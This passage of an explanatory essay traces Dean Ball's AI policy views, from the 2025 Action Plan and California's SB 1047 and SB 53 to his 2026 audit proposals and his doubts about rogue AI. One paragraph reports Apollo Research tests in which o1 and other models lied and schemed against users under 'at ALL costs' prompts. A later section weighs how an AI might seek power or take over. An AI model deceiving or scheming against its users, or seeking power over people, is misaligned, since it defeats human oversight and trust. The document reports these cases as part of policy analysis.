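Ball joined the White House the same month he published the paper. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Ball was its main staff drafter, but three senior officials signed it: the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio as national security adviser. The plan is therefore stronger evidence of what the administration would accept than of what Ball wanted.

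The White House warned in the plan that leading AI models could soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with the developers. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, because even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan did not require companies to submit their models for testing.

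The section on biosecurity was firmer. Scientific institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. The administration wanted to enforce this requirement rather than rely on promises, and it wanted suppliers to share data so that a suspicious customer turned away by one could not simply order from another. This was close to the approach Ball had favored in early 2024, when he argued for controlling the physical steps of making a weapon.

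The plan was ambiguous on state AI laws. It directed agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's regulatory climate and to limit funds where state rules might make the money less effective. But it said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation," without specifying which laws those were. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that a proposed congressional moratorium on state AI regulation had recently failed after pushback, and said it was unclear whether an executive branch effort would meet the same resistance.

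The plan included neither private governance nor mandatory disclosure by frontier labs, although Ball had proposed both before he joined the government. That same month, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper Ball had written with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and finished before taking the job. It carried a note that it did not necessarily reflect government policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

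Ball's private governance paper explains the reasoning, repeating his earlier point that model-based thresholds soon become outdated. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, also fell below many existing thresholds even though they were clearly at the frontier. A law aimed at the company can cover all its models, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices.

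In June 2026, Ball wrote that he had raised catastrophic risks as a White House staffer and in his contributions to the plan, but that some officials and outside allies had ignored or mocked those risks. He regretted not countering their advice more forcefully. He wrote this after the administration had begun to take the risks seriously, but the plan's passages on weapons and cyberattacks are consistent with his account.

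### Preemption

Some of those officials and allies thought state transparency laws were a bigger threat than an AI catastrophe. Ball called that a mistake. He wants national rules, and preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is one way to get them. But the state rules he worries about most are those that protect jobs from AI, rather than safety laws for frontier developers. In his 2025 paper, he returned to his worry about professional lobbies and added the example of a rule requiring a licensed human to review any AI work that competes with the profession's own, citing a Nevada bill. According to Wiblin's summary of the September 2025 interview, he also predicted that economic protection will drive AI policy more than long-term risk will.

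Ball designed his private governance scheme partly to work without Congress, which he doubted would act soon. States could adopt it one at a time, and the same private bodies could work across state lines, so a developer could follow one set of standards in several states. He still thought the scheme would work better under the federal government, because it had more of the expertise needed to judge the private bodies.

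ARI wants much narrower preemption, in which a federal law displaces state rules only on the subject it regulates, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and only if the federal framework is strong. Even if Ball accepted that for frontier safety, he would not get what he wanted, because state laws protecting lawyers or teachers from competition would survive. To remove those laws, Congress would have to preempt state law on subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

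### The June 2026 proposals

By June 2026 Ball was objecting to federal regulation of frontier models. In *What Should Be Done*, he argued that an executive order supposedly creating a voluntary testing program had in practice created a licensing system. The administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Fable, and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Ball agreed that the dangers were serious but objected, much as he had to SB 1047, that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

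He proposed starting with the labs' existing safety frameworks. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring labs to publish them, and he wanted Congress to do the same nationally. Private auditors, licensed by government, would then check whether each lab followed its framework. They would also examine how each lab controlled the use of AI to build better AI, since a lab might soon devote much of its computing power to models that outsiders never see. One auditor might specialize in cyber risks, another in biology and a third in automated AI research.

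Much of this came from his earlier work. The published safety plans resemble those in the 2024 essay with Kokotajlo, the licensed private bodies come from the 2025 paper, and the focus on companies rather than models comes from that paper and his work with Ramakrishnan. He still wanted screening of DNA orders, but he did not repeat the 2024 proposals on whistleblowers or on publishing the goals that models are trained to follow.

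Ball revised his private governance plan so that the safe harbor, once the main reason to join, became one option among several. Government could instead buy AI only from certified labs, or it could drop the original plan's voluntary approach and require the largest labs to get certified. He thought certification would matter even without a mandate, because large companies and insurers would avoid uncertified labs. These incentives partly address the objection in The Dispatch, since a lab that wants government contracts or corporate customers has a reason to join even if it does not fear lawsuits.

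The auditors would also have less authority at first. Instead of writing the standards, as Ball had proposed in 2025, they would begin by checking labs against rules the labs had written for themselves. Ball accepted that it was legitimate to criticize this. He replied that nobody yet knew how to write an excellent safety standard, that the labs were best placed to try, and that there was little time. After a few years, auditors who had audited several labs might agree on best practices, and either they or a government agency could turn them into a common standard. Until then, a lab with a weak framework could pass its audit by following that framework.

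Ball had agreed to join OpenAI but had not started, and he wrote that the post did not represent the company's views. Earlier that month the company had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, that plan would also write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law. The overlap is a reason for some caution, but Ball had told Calvin in 2024 that a simplified federal SB 1047 could work, and he had proposed licensed private overseers more than a year before OpenAI hired him. Ball wrote that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, came "very close" to his plan, though he called it imperfect and expected that passing a law and building up the auditors would take time.

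## Why Ball supported SB 53, and how others explained it

Within weeks of leaving the White House in August 2025, Ball was speaking in favor of SB 53. At the start of September he gave it a roughly 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of the month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom signed it on September 29 (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025, *Rapid Response*). Ball's deadline was tight, since Newsom could have waited until mid-October, but one correct forecast at 75 percent is only slight evidence of good judgment.

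Ball told Transformer that SB 53 probably would not calm the public's worries about AI, because requiring AI companies to disclose how they limited biological risks would not make the average American trust them more. But he said this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." In TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he called the bill a "victory for reasonable voices." According to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025), he also described SB 53 and a similar New York bill as "technically sophisticated" and mostly realistic about what AI developers can do.

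### His reasons

Ball gave his fullest explanation to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours on September 24, five days before Newsom signed the bill. He said he had opposed SB 1047 because he was less confident than its supporters about the catastrophic risks, thought its liability rules were premature and disliked its compute threshold. About a month after SB 1047's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview. Ball also said he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. He liked the final version of SB 53 and called it an example of "saner heads prevailing."

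o1-preview mattered to him because it had improved in a new way. Developers had mostly made language models more capable by making them bigger. OpenAI instead trained o1-preview as a reasoning model, and it did better the longer it worked on a problem. A week after the release, in Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, Ball wrote that on certain math tests the new models ranked among the top 10,000 or so people on Earth. The smaller o1-mini planned and coded simple iPhone apps for him in under a minute, for pennies. The models still made silly mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry," and did worse than older models on many ordinary prompts. But Ball thought the path to AI that could automate scientific research was "clearer than ever."

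A year later he told Wiblin that using o1 had convinced him that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was well within sight. He admitted that he had been slightly too optimistic about reinforcement learning. Even so, he predicted that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He expected that stronger versions of existing reasoning models could do it with a lot of search and no new architecture. A proof produced with AI came fourteen months later, in November 2026. It supports his view that mathematical ability was about to rise steeply, but does not by itself confirm his expectation about how AI would do it. Mathematical ability is a weaker argument for a law about catastrophic risk, because a model that can prove hard theorems may not be much use to someone planning an attack.

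Ball reported in *An Extraordinary Alien* that OpenAI, based on its own safety tests, now considered the bioweapons risk from its models "moderate," meaning they might give an expert some real help, probably by speeding up work the expert could already do. By the fall of 2025, he was writing in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that there was "sufficient real-world evidence" that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, though he did not list the evidence there. He still thought government would do more harm than good by telling developers how to reduce these dangers. He wanted developers to work that out themselves and tell the public what they were doing. Most of them already wrote documents describing this, so he expected the cost to be small.

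Ball's main complaint about SB 53 was that it kept the compute threshold "despite my best efforts," as he told 80,000 Hours. He would rather the law cover any company that had spent more than, say, $1 billion over the past year or two on developing AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Companies can deduct research spending from their taxes, so they already track it and have little reason to understate it.

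In *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed a national transparency law in exchange for a three-year freeze on certain state AI laws. Research spending would determine which companies the transparency law covered. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. SB 53's heavier duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a company with nothing to sell, however advanced its research was. A spending threshold would cover such a company, but it would miss a lab that found a way to build a dangerous model cheaply. Ball makes the same objection to compute thresholds.

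### How well his account fits the record

Ball told Wiblin that by the end he had been "moderately opposed" to SB 1047, that the last amendments were "quite productive," and that he could see a plausible case for the bill. He was much harsher at the time. In his August 2024 Hyperdimensional post on the amendments, subtitled "Concluding thoughts on a fundamentally flawed bill," he called the bill "premature and half-baked" and suspected that its real purpose was to make legislators feel important. He ended by repeating his charge from February that it would strangle AI.

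But in that post he also wrote that the amended bill would be among the "lightest touch" ways to respond if AI became so dangerous that releasing a model without government-mandated testing was wildly irresponsible. He did not believe AI was that dangerous yet.

Ball was also milder in conversation, and "moderately opposed" fairly describes how he sounded on podcasts, though not what he wrote. In August 2024, Labenz thanked him on The Cognitive Revolution for recognizing how much the bill had improved. After the veto, on the Lawfare podcast episode *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Ball gave Wiener credit for the late changes and said some attacks on Wiener and the bill's other backers had been unfair. When the host, Alan Rozenshtein, asked whether the bill's "kill switch" would effectively ban advanced open models, Ball pointed out that the drafters had removed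 that requirement for open models. He still said several of his major criticisms had gone unanswered.

Ball's stated reasons for opposing SB 1047 also changed. In August 2024 his main objections were the new regulator, the missing safety standards and the burden on open models. When Wiblin asked him in 2025 why he had opposed the bill, he mentioned none of these and instead named the compute threshold, which he had barely discussed in the August post. Later in the interview, he called a government body that oversees frontier labs "a very dangerous thing." SB 53 creates no such body and lets each company write its own safety framework, so two of his three main objections from 2024 applied much less to it. By emphasizing o1-preview, Ball may have understated how much the differences between the two bills mattered.

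The timing of o1-preview also fits poorly with his account. OpenAI released it on September 12, 2024, more than two weeks before the veto, but Ball still opposed SB 1047 and took the model as proof that compute thresholds would fail. He suspected that neither o1-preview nor o1-mini had used enough training compute to trigger SB 1047, the Biden administration's reporting rule or the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The models' abilities now depended partly on how much computation people used when running them, and he argued that government could police this only by monitoring everyone's use of AI. He concluded that regulating models in advance "might not work at all." The day after the veto, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that Newsom had been wise.

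These reactions are still compatible with what he told Wiblin. Some kind of law became more urgent if AI was improving faster than expected, but SB 1047 looked like the wrong law if training compute was a poor guide to ability. Ball made the connection in December 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Thresholds*, after several days of using the full version of o1. He discussed tests in which Apollo Research found that o1 and other frontier models would sometimes lie and scheme when they had a goal that conflicted with the user's. o1 did this more than any other model. The researchers had provoked the behavior by telling the models, for example, to achieve their goal "at ALL costs," so the tests did not show how often it would happen in normal use. Ball found the result troubling. He trusted the labs to "muddle through," but he favored transparency laws for frontier labs so that researchers, policymakers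 and the public could learn more.

That post is the best evidence for his account, because he wrote it a month before Wiener introduced SB 53. But o1-preview cannot be the whole explanation, because Ball had already told Calvin in August, before its release, that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 could work. He also backed SB 53 without the concrete example of a major problem that he had asked for in May 2024, settling for evidence of what the models could do.

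### When government should act

Wiblin told Ball that most people in AI safety want rules in place a few years before they become necessary, while Ball seemed to want to wait until the problem was clearly visible. Ball largely agreed with that description. He thinks a democratic government should usually react to problems rather than anticipate them, but makes an exception for threats that are already well defined.

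Ball's example was quantum computing. Mathematicians have strong reasons to believe that a large quantum computer could break the encryption most of the world relies on, and they know roughly what to do about it. The federal government has therefore set standards for new encryption methods before any such computer exists. Ball put defenses against biological and cyber attacks in the same category, though he said those problems were less sharply defined.

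Ball thought it was too early to decide how to govern AI systems as a whole. Researchers were trying to build models that could keep learning new skills after release, and nobody knew how they would do it. They might let a model take in far more text at once, in which case the rules would not need to change much. Or they might let a model keep rewriting its own parameters as it worked, which would create very different risks. Ball did not want to write a law that assumed either outcome. He was willing to support measures he thought would help in both cases, including transparency.

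Wiblin objected that a government that waits for certainty may act too late, because rules and institutions take time to build. Starting early would also let lawmakers see what worked and adjust it each year. The technology would keep changing, so there would never be a perfect moment to start. He compared Ball to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for himself, and asked whether it was irresponsible for Ball to leave his guesses about the future out of his policy advice if they were useful.

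Ball said he would bet his own money on his guesses, but that being 60 or 70 percent sure was not enough to justify a policy affecting millions of people. He said he distrusted his intuitions, and that regulation is hard to undo once people have organized themselves around it. He also expected advanced AI to transform government, so he saw little point in extending old institutions to cover it.

His reply addresses the danger of passing a bad law but not Wiblin's point about lead time. Ball did offer some evidence that early laws fail to anticipate actual harms. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, found that he had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. Ball noted that the main AI laws and policy documents, including SB 1047 and his own Action Plan, had not mentioned children's safety. The courts could respond anyway, and OpenAI began adding parental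 controls.

But lawsuits come after the harm, and Ball acknowledged in the same interview that they work poorly for the largest disasters. Once damages are enough to bankrupt a company, the threat of even larger damages gives it little extra reason to be careful. So the case for waiting is weakest for the catastrophes that SB 1047 and SB 53 were meant to prevent.

Ball also argued that the year between the two bills had done little harm, because no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because SB 1047 was aimed at rare disasters, mostly from models that did not exist yet, and its supporters would not have been surprised by a year without one.

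### Rogue AI

Ball supported SB 53 without coming to believe that AI was likely to turn against people. He told Wiblin that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was 80 or even 90 percent, but that the odds of a model deciding on its own to harm humanity were "quite low," though not zero. He argued that an AI seeking power would do better through trade than through violence, since the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. He added that it would also need control of physical systems, which people replace slowly. Some nuclear submarines, for example, are not due to retire until the 2050s.

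A business that becomes powerful enough can ignore what its customers want, which makes the argument about trade less reassuring. Ball had a similar worry and said it would be "a really big problem" if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion. He described a bleak future in which AI does nearly all the thinking, a few people collect the profits, and most others have little left to do.

Wiblin put the risk of catastrophic loss of control of AI at around 10 percent and asked what policies would make sense at that level. Ball said taking rogue AI seriously would mean tracking and licensing computing power around the world, as governments do with uranium. Wiblin thought this was too all-or-nothing and suggested less drastic measures, such as research into how models work, transparency rules and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that these would help in a wide range of situations, and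 said the danger of misuse alone justified many of them. He and Wiblin could therefore support the same bill despite disagreeing about the risk of losing control of AI.

Ball has wondered why safety advocates expect researchers to overcome every obstacle to more capable AI but not the obstacles to safer AI. A reader of *Thresholds* suggested an answer. When a model cannot do something, customers complain and the developer loses money, so the developer fixes it. A safety flaw may give no warning before it causes serious harm, and people other than the developer may suffer most of it.

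Ball's view of an AI takeover had changed little by 2026. In an essay that year explaining why he was not a "doomer," he argued that intelligence is not omnipotence and that taking over the world would require money and dealings with complex, unpredictable systems. But an AI would only have to be more capable than the people trying to stop it. Ball also expects AI to become part of much of America's critical infrastructure, which would remove some of the obstacles he describes. He has said that alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) may become a more central issue for him, depending on how well it works in widely used systems smarter than people.

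### How others read the change

Few people tried to explain Ball's change of position. Wiblin, who favors earlier regulation than Ball does, largely accepted Ball's own explanation. He highlighted the point in Ball's posts that reasoning models had made the risks seem close, which left Ball less uncertain about what a law would have to deal with.

Wiblin also said that SB 53 did "a little bit less" than SB 1047, but others saw a much larger difference. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor," and Transformer called it "watered-down." Transformer reported that after legislators removed the audits, catching a company that broke its own safety rules would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. If the bills differed that much, Ball could have opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 without changing any of his beliefs about AI.

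Others commented on Ball more generally. Labenz said in 2024 that Ball and other critics deserved credit for improving SB 1047. Project Liberty described Ball as a key figure in the push for a moratorium on AI regulation and quoted his praise for SB 53, but did not discuss his opposition to SB 1047.

Opponents of regulation attacked SB 53 without addressing Ball's support for it. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies, according to Project Liberty. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw the bill as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI compared it to California's 1970 environmental review law, which began as a simple requirement and ended up miring construction projects in long legal battles. Ball had made similar arguments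 about SB 1047 and its regulator.

Ball later took a job at OpenAI, but the company's position when he was praising SB 53 suggests that he did not back the bill to please the industry. In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom for a way around it. Lehane wanted developers to be treated as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down."
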